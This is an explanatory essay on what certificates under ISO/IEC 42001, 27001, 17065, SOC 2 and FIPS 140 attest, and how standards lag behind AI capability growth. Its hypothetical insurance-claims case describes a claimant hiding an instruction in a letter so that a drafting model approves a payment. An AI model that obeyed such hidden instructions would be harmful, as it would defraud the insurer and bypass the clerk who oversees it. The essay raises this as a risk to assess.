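# What certificates attest when technical standards lag behind the technology

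## What is a certificate, and who stands behind it?

A certificate, as industry and regulators use the word, is a written statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. It may cover a fire door, one version of a program, or the way a company looks after its customers' data. The requirements usually come from a technical standard, a document in which a committee of specialists sets out what a product or organisation should do. A buyer who cannot visit the supplier's factory or read its source code asks for the certificate instead, and in some industries the law or the contract requires one.

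Committees typically revise standards every few years, while software firms may release a new version every week, changing the medical devices and AI systems that run on it. What an older certificate still establishes depends first on what the certifier attested when it was issued, which varies considerably between kinds of certificate.

Conformity assessment is the general term for all such checking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it in their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (quoted from the edition of Slovenia's standards institute, SIST, 2020). The important word is "specified", which means that someone has stated the need or expectation, in detail or in general terms. An assessor can confirm that a lock resists every tool on the standard's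 list, but the assessment does not cover tools that nobody put on the list.

### What a certificate contains

A reader needs six facts about any certificate: who did the assessment, what they examined, against which requirements, by what method, on what date, and within what limits. Most of these appear on the certificate. For management system certificates, *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a summary by the International Accreditation Service (IAS), lists the compulsory items. They include the client's name and location, the effective date, the expiry or recertification date, the standard and its edition, and the certifier's name and mark. The edition matters because requirements can change between editions of the same standard. The certificate must also have a scope statement naming the activities, products and services covered at each site.

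That list omits the method, so the reader has to find it in the rules of the certification scheme. Testing measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure, as in the laboratory blood test used as an example on ISO's *Conformity assessment* web page. An inspector examines the thing itself, as in a regular fire extinguisher check, and may use professional judgement where the requirements are general. An auditor gathers information, largely from interviews, observation and records, and judges how far the organisation meets the requirements.

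Some relevant facts appear in the certifier's files but not on the certificate. *Question 37.15 Certification documents (8.2 of ISO 17021-1)* (2019), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, covers certificates for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. It requires certifiers to justify and record the exclusion of any requirement they treat as not applicable to the client, but to leave the exclusion off the certificate. Two firms can therefore hold certificates with the same wording even though their auditors applied different sets of clauses.

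Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certificate's statement of conformity gives the reader assurance but does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

### Supplier, customer or outsider

Three kinds of people can check whether a product conforms to a standard. When a supplier assesses its own product and states that it conforms, that statement is called a declaration. An assessment by a hired consultant still counts as a self-assessment if the consultant acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control.

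A customer can also check a supplier, for example by sending its own auditors to a factory. The vocabulary groups regulators and consumer organisations with customers because they represent users' interests. It has no special term for the statement that results from such a check.

Certification must come from a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user in what is being certified. Independence here means freedom from another party's control or authority. A certifier can meet this definition even if the supplier chooses and pays it, which is how most certifiers work.

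### Management systems, products and auditors' reports

A management system consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments, records and reviews an organisation uses to control some aspect of its work. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security and, since 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI. Bodies that certify such systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment* (ISO, 2015). According to its introduction, certification demonstrates that the system conforms to the specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. The client therefore sets some of the criteria for its own certification, and within what the standard allows, a company with modest objectives has less to achieve.

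The same text warns that every audit works from samples and so cannot guarantee complete conformity. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021) points out that the audit is not a check of legal compliance either, although the auditors do consider whether the system can keep the client within its legal duties. The client may not print the certification mark on a product or its packaging, where a shopper could take it for a verdict on the product.

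Product certificates come under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, *Conformity assessment*, 2012), which also covers processes and services and counts software as a product. A product certificate's scope identifies the product, the scheme, and the standards the product meets, with their publication dates.

Certification schemes differ in how much continuing assurance they give the buyer. Some require only type testing, in which a laboratory tests a representative specimen, with no further checks. Others add repeat tests. The most thorough also assess the supplier's quality system and later test samples from the production line and the open market. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), which assessors use to examine product certifiers, therefore qualifies surveillance with "if required". Where production continues, the client must agree to keep the product within the requirements,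 and must tell the certifier without delay about any change that may affect its ability to do so.

Cloud and software companies often offer a SOC 2 report, which is used like a certificate but isn't one. It contains an independent accountant's opinion, which can include reservations. The accountant examines the company's controls, such as access restrictions and backups, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which designed the report. The criteria cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

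In a Type I report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls as of a given date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the tests and their results. A company could get a clean Type I report for a control it introduced the day before that date, whereas a Type II report would show whether staff kept using the control up to the end of the period.

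### From the committee to the buyer

Suppose a hospital will not sign a contract with a payroll software firm until the firm has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The chain of organizations behind that certificate begins with a joint committee of ISO and IEC, where experts from national standards bodies draft the standard. At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve the standard before it is published.

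ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and it lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification. When a company calls itself "ISO certified", it means that another body has certified it to an ISO standard. ISO's committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, does write the rules for certifiers, including ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 17065.

The payroll firm buys a copy of the standard, sets up its management system, perhaps with a consultant's help, and picks a certification body. The consultant can't also be the certifier, because the certifier would then be reviewing its own work. For AI management systems, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence set more detailed rules in ISO/IEC 42006, published as ISO's *Information technology* (2025). Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management systems, or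 carry out a client's internal audits under some other name.

The hospital may never have heard of the certifier, and accreditation exists to address that problem. An accreditation body assesses whether a certifier is competent and follows the rules, and formally recognises it if so. IAS (2026), for example, accredits G-CERTI, a certification body in Seoul, to ISO/IEC 17021-1 from 17 February 2026, on a four-year cycle with periodic assessments. This accreditation covers G-CERTI's own competence, and G-CERTI still judges whether each of its clients meets a standard.

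Accreditation is optional unless a law or contract requires it. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, certifiers decide whether to seek it, usually from the national accreditation body. ISO also cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. The hospital can look up the payroll firm's certificate in CertSearch, an online database. According to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*, CertSearch holds only accredited certificates, so a certificate that is not listed may be forged or may merely come from an unaccredited certifier, and the hospital would have to ask which.

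Accreditation bodies in turn recognise one another's work across borders, which UKAS, the British accreditation body, sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Two international associations, IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories, ran these arrangements until 1 January 2026, when a single organisation, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over. ANAB, an American accreditation body, says on its *Global Accreditation Cooperation* page that it expects the old marks to remain in use until at least January 2029, so buyers will see both old and new marks for some time.

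The hospital pays the payroll firm for software, the payroll firm pays the certification body for audits, and the certification body pays the accreditation body for assessments. ISO and its national members sell copies of the standard. The hospital relies on the certificate but usually has no contract with anyone who did the checking. In ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO acknowledges that the client's payment is "a potential threat to impartiality". Under the same standard, the certified client remains responsible for conformity.

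### When the law refers to a standard

In the European Union, a standard can acquire limited legal force. The European Commission asks one of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a harmonised standard, which turns the requirements of a law into technical specifications. It has requested such standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, whoever follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product does not conform. A manufacturer may comply in another way, but must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption. For many products the manufacturer's own declaration is enough, but for others, including most medical devices above the lowest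 risk class, EU law also requires an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

### The three-year cycle

The payroll firm's certificate will normally run for three years. The firm first applies, stating the scope it wants, its sites, any relevant outsourced processes, and any consultant it has used. The certification body then works out the audit time based on the firm's size and complexity, the number of sites, and the risks involved.

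The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the firm's documents, settle the scope and judge whether the firm is ready, for instance whether it has planned internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2 they visit and look for evidence that staff follow the system and that it works. They record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity, which is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities on the same point can add up to a major one. The auditors are not allowed to suggest the cause or the remedy.

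People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Before they do, the firm must have corrected any major nonconformity and have a plan for the minor ones. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

Surveillance audits follow at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. They are done on site but need not cover the whole system. The auditors always look at earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits, changes, and the firm's use of the certification mark. In the third year a recertification audit examines the whole system, and the cycle starts again. Some certifiers have issued certificates valid for only one year, partly to make sure clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7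 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this practice because the certificate must show when the three-year cycle ends.

Between visits, the certifier relies largely on what it is told. It can audit at short notice or unannounced after a complaint or a significant change. It must suspend the certificate if, for example, the client no longer meets the requirements or refuses an audit. If the client does not fix the problem, usually within six months, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The client must report certain changes without delay. The examples IAS lists are changes in ownership or legal status, key managers and technical staff, addresses and sites, and the scope of operations, as well as major changes to the management system and its processes, but the list does not include a new release of the payroll software.

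## What does a management-system certificate say?

Auditors who certify a software firm to ISO/IEC 27001 assess how it manages security and do not test its software. Auditors who certify an AI management system likewise assess how the organisation manages its AI systems, without testing the systems themselves. They use ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). It sets requirements for how an organisation decides what its AI systems are for, what could go wrong with them and who has to act.

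Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply for certification, even a sole trader. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, a single department of a larger company can also apply, as can a new business that is not yet fully operational. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page reports that more than 100 organisations are working towards certification with one certifier, and suggests presenting the certificate in tenders.

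### From context to improvement

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO/IEC 27001 has the same clause numbers and titles and much of the same wording, because ISO uses a common structure for its management-system standards. A firm that already runs an information-security system can therefore build on it, and a certifier may audit both systems in one visit.

Clause 4, on context, requires the firm to list the circumstances that affect its use of AI, such as laws, contracts and competitors. The firm must also determine its role, since a company that trains models faces different requirements from one that only uses them. It then decides whose needs the management system will address and what the system will cover. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. The policy must commit the firm to meeting applicable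 requirements and to continually improving the system.

Clause 6 covers planning. The firm sets objectives, which should be measurable if practicable, and designs two kinds of assessment. In a risk assessment, it looks for anything that could help or hinder its AI objectives and estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society. In an impact assessment, it considers how an AI system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and it uses the results in the risk assessment. ISO/IEC 27001 has no clause corresponding to the impact assessment.

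Clause 7 covers support, mainly competent staff and controlled documents. Clause 8, on operation, requires the firm to carry out its plans. The firm must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change. It must also control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones.

The last two clauses are about checking. Under clause 9, the firm decides what to measure and how, audits itself at planned intervals, and reports to top management. The management review must consider past nonconformities, audit results and changes in the firm's circumstances. Under clause 10, the firm corrects each nonconformity, looks for its cause and asks whether the same problem could happen elsewhere.

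None of these clauses sets an error rate, a test score or a limit on what an AI system may do. Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing controls, comes closest. It suggests that a firm might choose the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses, and set its own target score.

### The firm's own risk criteria

Before assessing risks, the firm must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For each risk, it estimates the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood, then determines the level of risk and compares it with the criteria. The method must be able to give consistent and comparable results when repeated, so an auditor can object if the results depend on who carries out the assessment.

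The firm then chooses controls, meaning any measures that change a risk, for the risks it has decided to treat. It compares its choice with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any necessary controls. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, from policies and data to suppliers and customers. Many require the firm to define and document something. For example, the control on verification and validation requires the firm to document its tests and the criteria for using them, but the firm chooses which tests to use. A firm may leave out controls that it does not need, and must add its own if the list lacks any that it needs.

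The firm records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists all the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. A company that buys its models ready-made might exclude the control on acquiring training data because only its supplier acquires that data. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the same kind of statement for its own list of security controls. Finally, the responsible managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the remaining risk.

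Suppose two banks use the same model to screen loan applications. One tolerates one wrongful refusal in every thousand decisions, the other one in every fifty. Both could get a certificate if each can justify its criteria, applies them and has identified its legal duties. This freedom is reasonable because the standard also covers hospitals, armed forces, carmakers and recruiters, and no single error rate would suit them all. But a customer cannot tell from the certificate which bank is stricter. The statement of applicability might not help either, since it lists controls and need not give thresholds, and the firm only has to make the controls available to outsiders "as appropriate".

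### What auditors sample, and for how long

Certifiers follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additional ones for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). NABCB, India's accreditation body, lists the clauses of both side by side in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for assessing certifiers. Auditors have to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls that its risk assessment calls for, and whether the client has achieved its objectives for the system. The second task limits the client's freedom, because an auditor can challenge a risk assessment that leads to too few controls.

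The first visit usually lasts two days, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certifier. In the main audit, the auditors check samples. If the firm changed its AI systems thirty times in a year, they might pick four of those changes and trace each from the request through the risk assessment and test results to the final approval, which would leave them with no direct evidence about the other twenty-six. At the closing meeting they have to warn the client that sampling introduces uncertainty, and their report has to include a disclaimer about it. The report goes to the client, so a customer who sees only the certificate will not read the disclaimer.

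Auditors may not see everything they would like to sample. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If not, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

The time available depends first on how many people work on AI. In Annex A of its final draft, ISO/IEC starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts the result for other factors. The accounting firm Sensiba gives the baseline figures in Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*:

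| People working on AI | Producer of AI systems | Developer or provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 auditor days | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

A firm with ten people building a simple image classifier therefore starts from the same figure as a firm with ten people building a powerful general-purpose model. The adjustment factors may make their final figures differ, but a more capable model does not by itself raise the headcount, and could lower it if the firm needs fewer staff as a result.

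ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum experience for auditors. Each needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. The leader of an audit team normally also needs experience auditing AI management systems. Few people had any when the standard came out in 2025, so for up to two years after its release, three information-security audits can count instead. The audit team as a whole has to understand the technology within the certificate's scope.

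### The wording of the certificate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry two items in addition to those that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires: the version of the statement of applicability on which the certifier based its decision, and a notice that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), from the certifier ISOQAR, recommends that the scope statement give the firm's role, its AI activities and their boundaries, and refer to the statement of applicability.

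The rules on advertising a certificate go beyond the ban on putting the certification mark on a product. Clause 8.3.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows a firm to state on its packaging that it has a certified management system, if it names itself, the standard and the certifier. The statement must "in no way imply" that the product, process or service is certified. Clause 8.3.4 extends this restriction to websites, brochures and other documents. A firm may not refer to its certificate in a way that suggests the certifier has approved a product, service or process, or that the certificate covers activities or sites outside its scope.

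A company could therefore write "our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" and name the certifier, but it could not write "ISO-certified AI". If it did, the certifier would have to act, for instance by demanding a correction, suspending the certificate or going to court. Customers could still draw the wrong conclusion from the accurate wording.

A firm that wants a certificate for the AI product itself can seek one separately from a product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065. The certifier assesses the product against the requirements of a product scheme, and can accept the management-system certificate as part of its evidence to avoid repeating work. The difference between product and management-system certificates also matters for the law. The AIQI Consortium points out that the EU's AI Act is aimed at individual AI systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about an organisation's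 practices.

### A firm replaces its model

A hypothetical firm of forty people sells insurance companies an AI service that reads claimants' letters and drafts replies, which a clerk checks before sending. In January the firm gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "the provision of an AI service for drafting replies to insurance claims". In February it replaces the small language model behind the service with a far more capable one from another supplier. The new model can also search the web, write and run programs, and operate the insurer's claims software.

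The firm must first decide whether this is a significant change, a term that ISO/IEC 42001 does not define. The guidance in Annex B mentions changes in technical complexity, level of automation and data sensitivity as possible reasons for a new impact assessment. On that basis, the firm would find it hard to call the change minor. It has to repeat the risk and impact assessments and keep the results.

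Despite its age, the standard can cover risks that it does not name. Annex C lists seven sources of risk, including hardware faults and immature technology, but the committee stated that the list was not exhaustive. The firm must look for whatever could go wrong with this model in this service. Suppose its staff realise that a claimant could hide an instruction in a letter, and that the new model might follow it and approve a payment. Annex B names only data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as security threats, not hidden instructions. The firm must still treat the risk if it exceeds the firm's criteria, and must design its own control if nothing in Annex A is enough.

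In this way, a standard from 2023 can oblige a firm to deal with a danger that the committee never listed. How well this works depends on the people doing the search. If neither the staff nor the auditors think of hidden instructions, the firm can complete every required document and still be exposed. The criteria also matter, because a firm with a high tolerance for risk could identify the problem and accept it.

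Several documents have to change:

- the risk assessment and the impact assessment
- the plan for treating risks, which needs management's approval if it changes
- the statement of applicability, if the firm adds or drops a control
- the specification, test records, deployment plan, technical documentation, user information and supplier records, as far as the firm's chosen controls require them

The auditors may not see this for months. A new model is not among the examples of changes that a client must report without delay, and the firm could argue that its management system works as before. The certifier would then not learn of the change until the first surveillance audit. If that audit is in December, customers will have used the new model for ten months.

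In their report on that visit, the auditors must note significant changes and the current version of the statement of applicability. They have few criteria for judging the new model other than the firm's own. The AIQI Consortium says no widely adopted standard fully covers consistent performance when a firm retrains a model or changes the underlying technology.

The certificate stays valid throughout, provided that the firm followed its procedures, because the firm still manages its AI in the way the certifier attested. However, the printed details may go out of date. If the certificate cites version 3 of the statement of applicability and the firm now works from version 4, a customer who asks for the current statement will see that the versions differ. The surveillance clauses require the auditors to put the new version in their report, but do not require the certifier to reissue the certificate.

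The result would be different if the firm used the new model to settle claims without a clerk, because that service would fall outside its scope statement. The firm would have to apply for an extension before presenting the service as covered. If it had skipped the new assessments, the auditors should record a nonconformity. The certificate would still be valid unless the certifier suspended it, and NABCB's checklist requires suspension for persistent or serious failures.

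### Five gaps between a certificate and safety

An outdated standard is only one possible explanation when a certified product or firm fails. The table lists five gaps, each with an invented example.

| Gap | What happened | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The fault lay outside what the certifier had certified. | A bank has a certificate for its fraud-detection department. A chatbot run by another department leaks customers' data. |
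| Criteria | The standard did not require what was needed. | A baby monitor passes every electrical test in its standard, which has no rule on passwords. A stranger logs in with the factory password. |
| Audit | The assessor missed or ignored a nonconformity. | A firm's rules require two people to approve each software release. Half the releases have only one signature, but the auditor samples three that have both. |
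| Change | The product or organisation changed after the assessment. | A laboratory certifies version 2.1 of a firewall. The manufacturer introduces a security flaw in version 2.2. |
| Reading | The user inferred more than the certifier had attested. | A school buys a tutoring program from a maker with an AI management certificate, and assumes that the program's answers are correct. |

Standards lag, the time it takes for certificates to reflect a standard that accounts for new technology, can cause a criteria gap. A gap may also arise because a committee knows about a danger but leaves it out of the standard, either because its members disagree or because they think the remedy is too expensive, and faster revision would not prevent this.

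One failure can also involve several gaps. Suppose that a claimant uses a hidden instruction to obtain money through the insurance service in March. If the firm never reassessed its risks after replacing the model, it broke a requirement of the standard, so the criteria were adequate on this point. This is a change gap, because the certifier assessed the firm before the replacement. If the same fraud happened the following January, after auditors had visited in December and overlooked the missing assessment, there would also be an audit gap. If the insurer believed that the certificate covered the model's resistance to fraud, it misread the certificate from the beginning.

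### A conformity verdict compared with a fuller one

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University, divides clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions, each about one requirement. Its method first gives a conformity verdict on each question, as an auditor would. It then assesses what that verdict leaves out: how mature the firm's practice is, which part of the AI system it concerns, how mature it ought to be given the risk, and what the firm should do next. An assessor measures maturity by giving scores from 0 to 4 for traceability, day-to-day use, monitoring, improvement and coordination between the parts of the system.

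The researchers tried the method on Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of mobile robots, using a full set of records they wrote for it. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9%. Only 49 of those 143 answers, or 34.3%, reached "high assurance", which required an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. With other cut-offs and ways of combining the scores, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

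These figures cannot show how common the problem is among real firms, because the researchers invented the evidence and set the thresholds. Meridian would not have obtained a certificate in this state, since seven of its failures were major nonconformities, which a firm must correct before certification. But the case shows how a firm can satisfy most of the individual requirements and still have weak oversight of its AI in use. Meridian averaged 2.78 for traceability but 1.86 for monitoring. It did not monitor its models' performance in service, and its management system's scope excluded the network that carried stop commands to its robots.

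Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, but then pulled over, as it was programmed to, while the pedestrian was still underneath. ISO and IEC had not yet published ISO/IEC 42001, so Cruise could not have been certified to it. The researchers used public reports to assess how Cruise's conduct would have measured up to the standard.

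Only 51 of the 159 questions could be answered, and 50 of those revealed nonconformities. Two examples show what the fuller verdict adds. One concerned the company's communication and disclosure, the other the car's behaviour after the collision. Both were rated as major nonconformities under the conformity verdict. The fuller verdict also placed the first in the company's governance and the second in the software that made driving decisions. The first therefore requires better disclosure and internal review, while the second requires validation of the control software and a way to keep the car stationary.

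The researchers acknowledge that the count of 50 out of 51 is weak evidence about Cruise as a whole, because accident reports describe failures and rarely mention routine work done well. They also used the same reports to score the case and to interpret the result. One analyst drew up all 159 questions, and the study did not test whether independent assessors would give the same scores. It provides no evidence that a company with the fuller verdict would have prevented the accident. Both verdicts rely on evidence about how the company managed its AI. To find out whether a robotaxi stays still after hitting someone, an assessor would have to test its control software. The CEDAR-42001 method does not include such testing, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not attest to it.

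## How far behind do standards run, and which parts go out of date?

A standard's lag behind the technology builds up over five stages. First, someone has to notice that the technology has changed in a way the standard does not cover. A committee then drafts new text, and national standards bodies vote on it. After publication, certified firms get a transition period to adapt. A certificate reflects the new text only after an auditor or laboratory has checked the firm or product against it.

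### From a new danger to a new certificate

The time it takes to notice that a standard needs revision is not fixed. ISO committees must review each standard every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it, though they may start a revision sooner. Because a review can confirm the existing text, the five-year rule doesn't limit how old a standard can get. For example, NewPages' *ISO 13485 Update 2025* describes a review of the quality-management standard for medical devices that ran from January to June 2025 and left the 2016 text unchanged.

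In AI, even people whose job is to follow the field find this stage hard. The leaders of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by governments, wrote an article in Transformer titled *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

ISO limits how long drafting and approval can take, counting from when members approve the project, and may cancel the project if the committee misses its deadlines. According to training slides from Norway's standards body, Standards Norway, the default path to publication takes up to 36 months and the shortest about nine. On the shortest path, the committee skips its internal drafts and goes straight to the version on which all national bodies vote. Translating that version takes eight weeks and the vote takes twelve, which together make up about half of the nine months. A final vote, if the committee wants one, adds eight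 weeks.

Some committees need more time than they planned. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records that a committee on trade documents moved a revision from the 24-month development track to the 36-month one after the project leader judged that 24 months would not be enough. The committees writing standards for the EU's AI Act have also run late.

The transition to a new edition can take as long as drafting it. According to IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023), ISO published the current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 on 25 October 2022, and certifiers could keep issuing certificates to the 2013 edition until the end of April 2024. Those certificates remained valid until 31 October 2025 at the latest. A firm could therefore get its first certificate against the old text about eighteen months after ISO had replaced it.

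The last stage usually falls within the transition period, because a certifier can combine the check with a surveillance or recertification audit. IAF required at least half an auditor day for the check at a recertification audit, and a full day otherwise. For a product, the last stage means testing a particular version, which can take longer. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that in April 2025 OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shipped algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and that the certificate covering them followed about 19 months later.

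Suppose a new danger appears just after ISO publishes a standard. If the committee waited for the five-year review, took the default 36 months to revise the standard and allowed a three-year transition, the last certificates against the old text would expire about eleven years after the danger appeared. If the committee acted at once and took the shortest path, a firm that moved quickly could be certified against the new text in little more than a year.

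### Four standards and their dates

The long version of this calculation roughly matches the history of ISO/IEC 27001. The table gives dates for that standard and three others: FIPS 140, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data); IEC 62304, which covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical device software; and ISO/IEC 42001.

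| Standard | Older text | Newer text | Years between | End of the older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2013 | 2022 | 9 | October 2025 |
| FIPS 140 | 2001 (140-2) | 2019 (140-3) | 18 | September 2026, except in existing systems |
| IEC 62304 | 2006 | 2015 (amendment) | 9 | No common date, since regulators set their own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | 2023 (first edition) | Not applicable | Not applicable |

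The 2022 list of information security controls has eleven new ones, including one on the use of cloud services. Amazon had been selling such services since 2006, seven years before the previous edition came out. Most of the delay in this case came before the committee began drafting, though it could have acted sooner.

FIPS 140 took longer still. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the scheme with a Canadian agency, gives the timetable in its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and the scheme accepted the first modules for validation against it in September 2020. Modules certified under the older requirements moved to a "historical" list in September 2026, when those requirements were 25 years old. Agencies may keep using these modules in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones.

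A standard's publication date can also make it look newer than it is. FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, so they were already seven years old when the Secretary approved them. NIST describes "few major technical requirement changes" from FIPS 140-2. A new certificate lasts five years. The register of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, an encryption library for the Go language, as valid until 12 November 2031. A buyer that year could still be relying on general requirements written nineteen years earlier.

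ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have been revised. If ISO follows the five-year rule, the standard's first review is due by 2028. If a revision then takes the default drafting time and has a three-year transition, firms could hold certificates to the 2023 text until about 2034.

### How much AI changes in the meantime

Nobody has a single measure of how fast AI changes, but one widely used trend allows a rough comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model is usually several times faster. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

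Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. If the trend continues, the growth during any delay is:

growth = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

At this rate, the length of task that models complete would double 3.3 times in a year, growing about tenfold between one annual audit and the next. In three years it would double ten times, growing by a factor of 1,024. A certification cycle, ISO's default drafting track and the transition to the current ISO/IEC 27001 each last three years.

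The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave two longer estimates, one for the period since 2019 and one for models released since 2023. The table applies the formula to all three doubling times.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times |
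| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 330 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | about 1,000 times |

Small errors in the doubling time also matter over three years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a 10% error either way in the 3.6-month doubling time would put three-year growth between about 550 and 2,200 times.

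A more basic reason to distrust the largest figures is that it isn't clear what they would mean. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. A thousandfold increase would bring this to about 27,600 hours, or nearly fourteen years of full-time work for one person. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The trend may also slow down or speed up before anyone can measure horizons of that length.

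The trend also does not apply equally to everything AI does. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

Above all, task length does not measure risk. A model that can finish a longer programming task may be no more likely to leak a customer's data, and a weak model can do serious harm if a hospital relies on it for the wrong decision. A certified firm may also keep the same model for years while newer models improve. The formula shows how much more a firm could delegate to a new model by the next audit. Even at the slowest of the three rates, after one year the firm could delegate programming tasks more than three times as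 long. How outdated this makes the standard depends on what its clauses require.

### Clauses that name a technique and clauses that require a review

Readers can see when a clause goes out of date if it names a technique or sets a threshold. NIST keeps a table of algorithms with the dates on which its scheme stops accepting them. The table includes Triple-DES, an old encryption method. Until 31 December 2023, laboratories could submit new modules that encrypt with Triple-DES. The next day, NIST moved the FIPS 140-3 modules that used it to the historical list. NIST still allows decryption with Triple-DES so that agencies can read their old files.

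NIST is now preparing the same step on a larger scale. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) identifies the standards whose algorithms a quantum computer could break and those that products will have to use instead. Buyers can check existing certificates against it. The entry for the Go module names each approved algorithm, so if researchers break one, a buyer can find the certificates that mention it.

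Naming techniques can also delay security improvements. An agency that may use only validated cryptography has to wait months for a certificate that covers the better algorithm, even if the software already contains it.

Clauses that require a review of risks age differently. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001, like its counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, requires a firm to compare its controls with the list in Annex A. The 2022 edition changed the clause's wording only slightly but replaced the list. The number of controls fell from 114 to 93, mostly because the committee merged old ones, though eleven were new. According to IAF, the effect on certified firms "need not be significant", since a firm should already have had every control its own risks required.

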